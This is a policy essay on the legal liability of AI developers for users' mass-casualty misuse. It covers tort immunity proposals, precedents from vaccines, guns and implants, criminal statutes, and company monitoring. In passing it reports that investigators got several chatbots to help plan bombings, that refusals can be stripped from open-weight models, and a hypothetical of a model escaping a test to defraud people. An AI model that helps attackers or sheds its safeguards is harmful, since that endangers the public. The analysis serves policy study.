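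The Act's definition of terrorism does not mention the attacker's motive, so its protection could be quite broad. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas music festival from a hotel in 2017, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued more than a thousand victims. It asked federal courts to declare that the Act barred their claims because the festival had used an approved security company. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument.

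A general-purpose model would probably not qualify, because nobody builds it specifically to stop terrorists, but a filter that detects requests for weapons might. Congress could go further and offer the same protection to any developer whose safeguards passed a government test. The test would then replace most of the threat of damages. Approval under the Act normally lasts at least five years, and a filter that stopped jailbreaks when it was approved might stop very few by the end of that period.

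## Should developers pay for crimes their users commit?

Developers should probably pay when reasonable safeguards would have stopped the crime. Making them pay no matter how careful they were is harder to justify, and some critics want to protect them from nearly all claims over their users' crimes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a detailed case for protection. He would offer developers a bargain similar to the SAFETY Act's, in which a company that passes inspection owes nothing for its users' misuse.

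### The case for making developers pay

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the poisoning case that was the attacker, but the threat of damages doesn't deter someone who has no money. The developer is the next best choice, and a promising gatekeeper, because it receives the requests and one filter covers all its users.

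The victims also had no contract with the developer, so they could not have bargained for a safer model. The economists Philipson, Sun and Goldman show why that matters in a model of product safety. If customers know exactly how dangerous a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one, and the maker has a reason to improve it even without liability. If they don't know, the maker adds safety only up to the point where

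c_s + d_s = 0.

Here c_s is the extra production cost of slightly more safety, and d_s is the resulting change in expected legal costs, which is normally negative. Without liability, d_s is zero, and any safety feature that costs money loses the developer money. Public knowledge of the danger doesn't change this for bystanders, because they aren't customers. The customer who cares most about the danger is the poisoner, who regards it as a benefit. A developer's conscience and reputation also give it some reason to add safety, but neither depends on the size of the victims' losses the way damages do.

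The argument for making developers pay is stronger when the attacker can't, but only up to a point. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier modelled products whose buyers injure other people and can't pay for the harm. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) summarises their finding that it can be best to make the manufacturer pay what the buyer cannot. But it may be better to hold only buyers liable when they differ a lot or know things about themselves that the manufacturer doesn't. AI users differ enormously. A developer that raised everyone's price to cover the harm done by a few murderers would drive away some harmless users and hardly any murderers. Liability works better if the developer can identify dangerous users and refuse to serve them.

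### Ball's case against it

Ball accepts that developers should be liable for their own accidents, such as a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people, but he objects to making them liable for what users do. He expects AI to become a platform that most other activity depends on, like electricity, railways or the telephone network. American law largely protects the companies that run such platforms from claims over misuse. People swindled over the phone cannot sue the telephone company, although homeowners can sue an electricity company if its badly maintained line starts a fire.

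He also doubts that foreseeability can limit liability for something as general as intelligence. He imagines a world where people have the minds of apes until somebody finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and starts selling the water. If the seller had to pay for every foreseeable misuse of intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water.

The comparison between AI developers and telephone companies is weaker than it looks. A telephone company carries a swindler's words without adding any, is usually not allowed to listen to them, and has to serve almost anyone who pays, whereas a developer's model writes the answer, and the developer can read the request and close the account. Ball himself points out that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, which frontier AI is not.

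Under negligence, the seller of the water would owe damages only for crimes that reasonable care would have prevented, such as a massacre by a customer who had said he wanted the water while he planned it. The fertiliser cases suggest that American judges are, if anything, too ready to protect a company from liability for a stranger's crime. Ball's argument is persuasive for a model that teaches general chemistry to someone who later misuses it, but much less so for a model that helps a user make a poison after he has explained what it is for.

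Ball also worries that lawyers will sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus carelessly and injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the injury. A legislature could limit each defendant's liability to its share of the blame, but victims of a deliberate attack would then lose most of their damages.

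### Inspection in exchange for immunity

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private organisations to write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one and be audited every year. While it remained certified, nobody could sue it in tort over a user's misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Its other legal duties, such as those under consumer protection law, would not change.

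Ball wants several organisations to compete, because he thinks nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI and a single regulator would adapt too slowly. The danger is that developers would all choose the most lenient organisation. To prevent that, the commission could revoke the licence of an organisation that ignored violations, and every developer that organisation had certified would immediately lose protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid an organisation that also certified careless ones.

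This threat may not be credible. If one organisation certified most of the industry, revoking its licence over a failure at one company would expose all the companies it certified to lawsuits, so officials would be reluctant to do it. Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that choose them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a common fund. Those auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Ball suggests limiting how many of an organisation's staff may come from the AI industry. A commission that assigned the auditors would probably do more to keep them honest, though it would also remove some of the competition he wants.

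In the poisoning case, the families would recover nothing from a certified developer that had been merely careless, and Ball proposes no fund to compensate them. But he does offer a variation better suited to catastrophes, in which the immunity would apply only to harms below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that limit, a certified developer would either have no protection or be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done roughly the reverse, protecting developers only when the harm was very large.

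Ball still asks something of developers in return. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, a From the New World post written against SB 1047, proposes that Congress separate users' liability from researchers' and give developers of language models protection modelled on internet law, with no inspections in exchange.

### What liability could cost

Ball argues that without a statute, judges and juries would write the first safety standards for frontier AI one unusual case at a time, and that a single bad ruling could set the industry back by months while it competes with China. For common injuries, courts can work this way, since every standard of care begins with uncertain cases and judges can examine harms that really happened. The process works poorly for catastrophes because companies settle most suits without leaving a precedent, and several massacres might occur before courts established what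 reasonable care means. For the largest harms, a legislature or regulator would do better to write at least a minimum standard in advance.

Fear of lawsuits may also make models too cautious, because a developer could lose billions by helping a poisoner but only a little revenue by refusing a toxicologist. Weil (2024) responds in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so building a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable.

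That is true only if the developer can charge for most of the benefit its model provides. Suppose a model's help with chemistry benefits the public by $500 million a year, mainly through new medicines, and contributes to $100 million of expected harm that no reasonable safeguard would prevent. The developer earns $50 million a year from this help.

- Gain to society: $500 million − $100 million = $400 million a year
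- Developer's result under strict liability: $50 million − $100 million = a loss of $50 million a year

Under strict liability, the developer would withdraw a service that society should want to keep. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for the remaining harm and would keep the service running. Lawmakers who prefer strict liability could subsidise research that uses the service, or let developers offer it only to verified laboratories, which would reduce the harm and keep most of the benefit.

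Another objection is that only the largest companies could afford the lawyers and insurance, so the industry would become more concentrated. A threshold like SB 1047's $100 million training cost would spare most small companies. Liability can also break an industry up. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites an argument by Ringleb and Wiggins that the threat of very large claims encourages companies to hand risky work to separate firms. This would be worse for safety than concentration if the small firms had little money to lose. Requiring insurance would help, but it would give large companies back some of their advantage.

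Juries may seem especially badly suited to judging a model's design. A 1985 article published by the Cato Institute describes a $1.3 million verdict over a vaccine. The plaintiff's case rested on the claim that the United States should have been using a different vaccine, which its manufacturer had abandoned. A jury that sees one injured child can easily overlook the thousands the vaccine protected, and a jury in an AI case will never meet the patients whose drugs a model helped develop.

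Jurors already use expert witnesses to decide whether surgeons were careless and whether aircraft were badly designed. Many questions about misuse are also less technical than they sound. A jury doesn't need to understand a neural network to decide whether a company should have read an alarming message that its own software had flagged. For harder questions, Congress could create a specialised court without juries, as it did for vaccine injuries.

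### If attackers switch to another model

Liability can change only the behaviour of developers that courts can reach. If it makes the leading American models refuse more requests, attackers may turn to an open-weight model, a stolen one or a foreign one. How much this matters depends on how many attackers switch and how good the alternatives are.

Suppose ten people a year seriously try to carry out a mass poisoning. Each would have a 1% chance of success without AI, 4% with the best open-weight model, and 10% with a leading model that answered their questions.

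- All ten use the leading model: 10 × 0.10 = 1 attack a year
- The leading model refuses, and all ten switch: 10 × 0.04 = 0.4
- It refuses, five switch and five go without AI: (5 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.25

Even if everyone switches to the open-weight model, liability prevents 60% of the attacks in this example, because that model is less helpful. If it were just as helpful, liability would prevent none of them.

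Leakage could even make attacks more likely. Suppose the leading developer monitors conversations, and its reports lead the police to seven of the ten people in time to stop them. The other three would carry out 3 × 0.10 = 0.3 attacks a year, compared with 0.4 if all ten used an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody would notice them. But a developer can refuse a request and still report it, so the police lose these reports only if attackers avoid the monitored model from the beginning. The most careful attackers will do that with or without liability. Others may not think of it, or may lack the skill to run a large model themselves.

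The gap between models also closes with time. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper, and so available to many more people, within roughly a year. If he is right, strict safeguards on the leading models mostly delay attackers. That delay is useful mainly if governments and companies use it to stockpile treatments, secure power grids and tighten the sale of dangerous chemicals.

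Honest customers may switch too. If an American model keeps refusing a toxicologist's questions, she may subscribe to a foreign competitor instead, which leaves the more careful company with less money for safeguards. Developers can limit this loss by verifying professionals' credentials, but a student without credentials would probably still leave.

Leakage is a good reason to expect less from liability, but it doesn't show that the leading developers should owe nothing. Their models usually offer the most capable help, and a company that carelessly helped a murderer is hardly excused because another company might have done the same. That possibility does matter in court, however, when victims' families try to prove that the crime wouldn't have happened without the model's help.

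### Who answers for an altered open-weight model

A developer can't recall a published model, so any negligence claim against the developer has to concern what it knew and did before release. A court could reasonably ask whether the developer had removed the model's refusals itself, as an attacker would, and tested what the model could do without them.

Two kinds of alteration arguably deserve different treatment. If someone strips out a model's refusals and it then explains how to make a nerve agent, the model already contained the dangerous knowledge when the developer released it. If someone trains a harmless model on a secret collection of weapons research, that person has added the danger. The alteration defence suits the second case better, and Galasso and Luo describe a similar rule for suppliers of raw materials. No court has settled how the defence or that rule applies to a model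 whose refusals a third party has removed.

The person who altered the model could also be liable, especially if he advertised it to criminals, but he may be anonymous and probably has little money. The operator of a website that hosts the altered copy is easier to find, though it would argue that Section 230 protects it because a user uploaded the file. A company that rents out access to the altered model would be the best target for liability, because it sees the requests and can refuse them.

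Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals of harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule rarely moves regulatory responsibility to the people who make the most dangerous changes.

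Ball argues that any liability for misuse would in practice become strict liability for open-weight developers, since a plaintiff could always say that keeping the weights private would have been safer. This overstates the problem, because a court applying negligence should also weigh what the public would lose if the weights stayed private, including independent research and competition. For a weak model, those benefits easily outweigh the small added danger. For a model that could help a novice kill thousands of people, Ball's prediction is probably right, and Weil would welcome that result, since he argues that developers should restrict access to a model if they can't be confident it is safe in the wrong hands.

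### Stolen models and foreign developers

If an attacker uses a stolen model, the victims can still sue the company that lost it, and the company may be liable. American courts have often refused to hold car owners liable when a thief takes an unlocked car and runs somebody over. But in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), after intoxicated young men started a bulldozer and it crashed through a house, California's Supreme Court held that the owner had a duty to secure it. The court reasoned that a bulldozer attracts curious people who can't control it and can do far more damage than a car. A powerful model resembles a bulldozer at least in how much damage it can do.

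The claim would fail if the developer's security had been reasonable, and even excellent security might not keep out a foreign intelligence service. But the threat of such claims still gives developers a reason to invest in security, which would remove one of the attackers' alternatives.

Foreign developers are harder to sue in the United States. An American court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant. It can hear almost any claim against a company based in its state. For other companies, the claim usually has to be connected to something the company deliberately did there. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey lost four fingers in a machine made by an English company. The US Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the company in New Jersey. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor, and no more than four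 had reached the state.

A foreign developer that sells subscriptions throughout the United States would have trouble making that argument. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court let people sue a carmaker wherever it had systematically served the market for the car that injured them. A developer that only posts its weights online, free to anyone, has a much better defence, because it hasn't targeted any one state. Congress might be able to widen the courts' power. In *Fuld v. PLO* (2025), the Court upheld a statute that let American victims of terrorism sue two Palestinian organisations in federal court over attacks abroad.

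Victims who won a judgment would still have to collect the money. Alibaba has business and investors in the United States, so a court might find assets to seize there, but a small laboratory in China may have none. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments, though they can refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest. In March 2025, Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China over its conduct early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China took no part in the case, so Missouri had to look for Chinese-owned property to seize.

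Such a judgment might keep a foreign company out of the American market, but it wouldn't remove its model from anyone's computer. For foreign open-weight models, governments probably have to rely more on diplomacy and on controlling the materials an attacker needs.

### Medical implants

Nobody has measured how liability changes the behaviour of AI developers, but the law has changed suddenly for other American industries. In 1990, a company called Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and earned only a few thousand dollars from the business. DuPont faced 651 suits and won every one that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

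Other suppliers became alarmed, especially as similar suits followed over silicone breast implants. In a survey for the device industry, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, and DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new inventions by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. American implant makers did worse than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers.

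Their economic model explains why a supplier might leave the market instead of raising its price. Let p be the price and l the expected liability cost per unit. The value customers place on a unit, after subtracting their own development costs, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the fraction who buy is 1 − p. The supplier earns (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest when it charges (1 + l)/2.

- With no liability (l = 0), it charges 0.50 and half the customers buy.
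- With l = 0.5, it charges 0.75 and a quarter buy.
- With l above 1, no price covers the cost, so it stops selling to them.

DuPont could stop supplying materials for implants because they made up a tiny part of its sales. A general-purpose AI developer could likewise stop serving biologists and chemists without losing much revenue. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the value of any injuries that suppliers' caution prevented. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

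The implant cases involved accidents, not deliberate misuse, and DuPont had no control over what Vitek did with its polymer. A developer that runs its own model has far more control. The result also isn't typical. Galasso and Luo cite two large studies, one of them their own, which found that higher liability was associated with more research on average, partly because companies worked on safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), their later study, found that litigation reduced new product launches in the affected medical device categories, but the effect didn't spread to other categories and patenting didn't slow.

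DuPont's experience is most useful as a warning about the harm weak claims can do. The company never lost a trial, so a rule that let courts dismiss baseless suits quickly could have prevented much of the loss in innovation without protecting careless companies. The same reasoning would apply after an AI-assisted massacre, when victims might sue every developer whose model the attacker had opened.

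### Pollution by subsidiaries

The evidence on pollution points the other way. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's polluted site only if the parent itself helped to run it. Some federal courts had held parents liable just for controlling the subsidiary, while others had already used a narrow rule. Akey and Appel could therefore compare factories in regions where the ruling reduced parents' liability with factories in regions where it changed little. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 factories each.

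Over the next five years, the factories in the first group released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than those in the comparison group. They didn't produce more goods, but they cut back on cleaner production methods, such as modified equipment, by 15–17%. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health, whose parent companies had the most to gain from the ruling.

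This is good evidence that companies take fewer precautions when they expect to pay for less of the harm. Pollution isn't deliberate misuse either, but a safeguard against misuse is also a cost that a developer can cut without selling less. The size of the effect may not carry over, though. Toxic waste builds up where inspectors can measure it, and the average cleanup costs $43 million, so a manager can anticipate the expense. An attack that might happen once in a century would be easier to ignore, with or without liability.

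### Vaccines

Vaccines are the best precedent for Ball's bargain, because Congress combined immunity with regulation and also compensated the injured. In the early 1980s, parents began to sue over brain injuries they blamed on the whooping cough component of the DTP vaccine, which also protected against diphtheria and tetanus. The DT vaccine, which lacked that component, provides a natural comparison. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. By 1986 DTP cost $14.58 more, and liability accounted for nearly 96% of its price.

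Congress created a compensation scheme in 1986 because it feared that manufacturers would stop making vaccines. The scheme began operating in 1988. Vaccine buyers pay a tax, now 75 cents per disease covered. Officials called special masters decide claims without a jury, and claimants don't have to prove fault. North Dakota State University puts the total paid so far at about $5.4 billion.

By 1995 the price of DTP, excluding the tax, had fallen 34% since 1988, while DT had become slightly more expensive. Philipson and colleagues looked for signs that vaccines had also become more dangerous. Reports of adverse events averaged 15.4 per 100,000 doses for five older vaccines and 9.3 for eight introduced after the scheme began, a difference that could be due to chance. These reports are a crude measure, because anyone can file one and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the problem.

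Despite this immunity, people who have gone through the scheme can still sue over a badly made batch or inadequate warnings, but not over a vaccine's design, as the Supreme Court confirmed by six votes to two in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* (2011) describes the case. Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures after a dose of DTP in April 1992. Four months earlier, regulators had approved an apparently safer version from the same company, but only for later doses in the series. Her parents argued that the company could have developed a safer vaccine but hadn't, and no jury could consider their claim.

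Philipson and colleagues argue that immunity does little harm when a regulator already demands more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce. The Food and Drug Administration arguably does, because it requires trials before anyone can sell a vaccine. When a regulator requires less than that threat would produce, immunity can make products less safe. California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so by this reasoning Ball's private organisations would have to be considerably stricter for immunity not to reduce safety.

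A vaccine-style fund would also be hard to set up for catastrophic misuse, because officials would have no steady record of injuries, as they do for vaccines, from which to calculate a tax. If the fund collected too little, the first attack would exhaust it and the government would have to pay the rest.

### Guns

Gun making is the only one of these industries that faced suits mainly over deliberate crimes. From 1998, more than thirty American cities and counties sued gun makers, often claiming that they supplied dealers who sold to criminals. Courts dismissed many of the suits, but the pressure helped lead Smith & Wesson to agree with the federal government in March 2000 to add safety locks and require its dealers to follow a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted the company, and in 2001 its owner sold it for $15 million, after paying about $112 million for it in 1987. An AI developer that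 tightened its safeguards alone might also lose business, though on a smaller scale, if its customers could easily move to a more permissive competitor.

Some victims also won settlements. In 2002, two snipers killed ten people in and around Washington, DC with a Bushmaster rifle that had disappeared from a gun shop in Tacoma. The shop had more than 200 guns it couldn't account for. In 2004, the shop and Bushmaster agreed to pay the victims and their families about $2.5 million.

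Congress ended most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes committed with their guns in 2005, with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. Victims can still sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it should have known was dangerous. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico failed to meet this second exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. The families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the same exception to challenge Remington's advertising, and received $73 million from its insurers in 2022, after Remington had gone bankrupt.

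Researchers can't easily tell whether the Act made gun makers less careful. American gun production rose from about 3.2 million in 2005 to 11.5 million in 2016, but sales also rose whenever buyers feared new restrictions. The Act applied to the whole country at once, and many states had already passed similar laws, so researchers have no clean comparison like the one for pollution. Gun crime is common enough that manufacturers can study which dealers supply criminals, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic attacks.

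If a criminal deliberately fires a gun, the Act treats the crime as the only legal cause of the injury in any claim over the gun's design. A similar law for AI would defeat the poisoning victims' design claim even if the missing filter would have cost almost nothing. Gun makers received this protection without having to satisfy a safety regulator, because federal law also prevents the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns. If Congress gave AI developers immunity before setting any minimum standard for their safeguards, the developers would be in much the same position as gun makers and would have less reason than vaccine makers to keep their products safe.

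## What crimes does the user commit, and how likely is punishment?

A person who uses AI to prepare a mass-casualty attack in the United States usually commits a serious federal crime well before anyone gets hurt, and several of these crimes carry life imprisonment. The main statutes cover the weapon and the plan regardless of how the attacker learned about them, and none mentions AI. The attacker's chance of punishment is much harder to estimate, because the plots on record are mostly the ones that police discovered.

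### The federal crimes

| Crime | Mental element | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological weapon** | Knowledge, and a non-peaceful purpose | Life |
| **Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification** | Knowledge | 10 years |
| **Making, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon** | Knowledge | Any term of years; death penalty if someone dies |
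| **Using a weapon of mass destruction** | None named, but an attempt requires intent | Life; death penalty if someone dies |
| **Teaching someone to make or use such a weapon** | Intent that the lesson serve a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the pupil intends one | 20 years |
| **Material support for a terrorist crime** | Knowledge or intent that the support will serve the crime | 15 years; life if someone dies |
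| **Material support for a foreign terrorist organisation** | Knowledge of what the organisation is | 20 years; life if someone dies |
| **Damaging computers** | Intent to cause damage | 10 years for a first offence; life if the offender tries to kill, or knowingly or recklessly causes a death |

The second biological offence, set out in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, is easier to prove than the first. Prosecutors could use it against a man who grew a dangerous bacterium in his garage but left no evidence of what he meant to do with it.

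The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020) defines "weapon of mass destruction" to include ordinary bombs as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The chemical weapons statute is narrower than its wording suggests. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman was prosecuted under it for spreading irritant chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them, and the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover such a local assault. The statute would clearly cover a poisoning that killed four hundred people.

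Congress passed the ban on teaching weapon-making after the Oklahoma City bombing, when a recipe for a similar bomb appeared online within hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) says the ban took three Congresses to pass, partly because of free speech concerns. The requirement of intent or knowledge protects chemistry teachers and explosives manufacturers. It also means that a user does not break this law just by asking a model for instructions, but probably does by forwarding the answer to a fellow plotter.

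The friend who lent the poisoner money and a garage would face a charge of material support for a terrorist crime. That offence covers help with any of a list of violent federal crimes, whether or not the motive is political. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*, knowingly supporting a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme carries up to 20 years in prison.

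### When a question becomes a crime

Asking a model how nerve agents work is not a federal crime, even if the person asking intends to commit murder. To convict someone of an attempt, federal courts require intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, meaning conduct that strongly corroborates the intent. A question is usually evidence of intent but not a substantial step.

Suppose the poisoner asks general questions about toxic chemicals in March, tells the model in April that he wants to kill a crowd, and buys ingredients in May. Prosecutors would have no case in March and a weak one in April. By May, they might not need to charge him with an attempt, because the federal definition of a chemical weapon includes the ingredients of a toxic chemical, unless the owner has a permitted purpose for them. His April message would be the best evidence that he had no such purpose.

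Conspiracy applies at an earlier stage, since it consists mainly of an agreement. But the agreement must be with another person, so a user who plans an attack only with an AI model has not committed conspiracy.

British law allows prosecution sooner. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, anyone who intends to commit an act of terrorism and does anything to prepare for it faces up to life imprisonment. A question to a chatbot could be enough if prosecutors proved the intent. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 doesn't require proof that the defendant planned an attack. It carries up to 15 years in prison for collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or viewing it online, without a reasonable excuse. The poisoner might therefore already be guilty in March if the model's answers were practical enough.

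However, Section 5 does not cover the poisoner, because British law requires terrorism to have a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and the poisoner has only a private grievance. After a teenager with no clear ideology murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, Jonathan Hall, who reviews the country's terrorism laws, recommended a new offence of preparing a mass killing. Hall has also warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", according to GNET, a research network on terrorists' use of technology.

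The British approach gives police more time, which matters a lot when the weapon is a pathogen. It also puts curious people at risk of prosecution, and chatbots increase that risk by making it easy to collect large amounts of alarming information in one evening.

### Longer sentences for using AI

Members of Congress have proposed extra punishment for some crimes committed with AI, mainly fraud. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the penalties for financial crimes, and the QUIET Act, which would do the same for certain impersonations by AI voice or text message. Neither bill had advanced past introduction by August. Prosecutors can also seek stiffer sentences under existing law. In February 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced that they would do so where AI made a crime significantly more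 dangerous.

An enhancement can't lengthen a life sentence, but it could matter for the preparatory crimes with lower limits, such as possessing a biological agent without justification. Even there, catching more offenders would probably deter better. If an offender has a 20% chance of capture and faces the full ten years:

- Expected sentence now: 0.20 × 10 = 2 years
- With five years added for using AI: 0.20 × 15 = 3 years
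- With the chance of capture doubled instead: 0.40 × 10 = 4 years

A sentencing enhancement for using AI might push plotters toward methods that are harder to detect. Someone who consults a commercial chatbot leaves records and may trigger a report to the police, unlike someone who uses a paper manual, so it would be odd to threaten the chatbot user with a longer sentence. If AI let someone attempt a larger attack than he could have managed alone, a judge can already take the scale of the intended harm into account.

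### Plots on record

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He fatally shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police later found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and fireworks. The records helped them reconstruct his plan, but he could not be prosecuted because he was dead.

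The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Federal authorities charged another man, Daniel Park, with material support for terrorism, accusing him of shipping Bartkus about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate. Park had flown to Europe after the bombing, and Poland sent him back to the United States. He died in custody that June, before trial.

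In November 2025, a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi. The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found that the al-Qaeda-aligned cell behind the attack had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). Indian police had arrested several suspects before the explosion, but had traced them through threatening posters in Kashmir, not through chatbot use.

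In some more recent cases, police made arrests before any attack took place. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning an extremist attack on a school, allegedly with the help of AI. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Not every case has an obvious ideology behind it. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) describes a police raid on the apartment of a "doomsday prepper", which led to the evacuation of 80 properties.

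OpenAI told the FBI about a user in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man, a 36-year-old farmer, spent 54 days in detention (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A court then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son, and he denies guilt.

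Prosecution matters less to fighters who already live beyond the reach of the police. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes how Boko Haram uses AI in combat and daily operations in West Africa. Members of one faction used it to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so they could jump over trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Some former members told Juelich that the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI remains conventional.

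People who commit computer crimes may never be arrested. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The company detected the activity and banned the accounts, but it did not name a suspect.

The odds of capture can't be estimated from these cases, because nobody can count the plotters who asked a chatbot for help and then gave up or escaped notice. The sample is also small. TRAC, which compiles federal court data, counts 111 prosecutions under the main explosives penalties in fiscal year 2026 through June, ten times the number of cases ICCT counted across two continents over nearly two years.

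After a bombing or a shooting, police usually identify the attacker quickly, but he is often dead. Biological attacks are harder to trace. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI took until 2008 to settle on a suspect, a government scientist who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The threat of a life sentence is a weaker deterrent to a plotter who expects that kind of delay.

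### What the company sees, and whom it tells

A plotter who uses a chatbot has to describe what he wants, which can improve the odds of catching him early. That matters most when the model doesn't refuse to help. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. When Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help.

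OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published eleven weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, explains how the company handles such users. Software scans conversations and behaviour for warning signs. Trained staff read what it flags in context, and can dismiss the alarm, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a date.

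Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier version of the rule, which allowed reviewers to report an imminent threat but did not require it. The newer wording is firmer, but OpenAI still decides which threats are credible. The courts are now considering whether it decided properly before Tumbler Ridge. NPR reports that OpenAI denies claims that its global affairs team blocked a call to the police.

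In October 2026, OpenAI added some milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily suspend the account if this keeps happening (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). These measures could calm an angry teenager, but a determined plotter could also take them as a sign to move to another model.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests, how many concerned specific targets or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of accounts it bans. Without those figures, people outside the company cannot tell whether 200 referrals is a lot.

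Stored conversations matter even when nobody reads them in time. Police who already have a suspect can use a warrant to get his chats, which may show both his intent and the names of his accomplices. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page show how quickly governments have taken this up:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
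| **Requests for account details and similar data** | 224 | 620 |
| **Requests for the content of conversations** | 75 | 146 |
| **Emergency requests** | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. American police can order a company to preserve existing records while they seek a warrant, but they can't recover a conversation the company has already deleted. A plotter who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no chat records with any company, though police may still find the chats if they seize his computer.

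Identity checks make tips and logs more useful, because a report about an anonymous account gives the police little to act on. OpenAI already uses an outside company, Persona, to confirm the age of adults whom its software has mistaken for teenagers. Extending such checks to everyone would link more accounts to real people, but users would lose some privacy.

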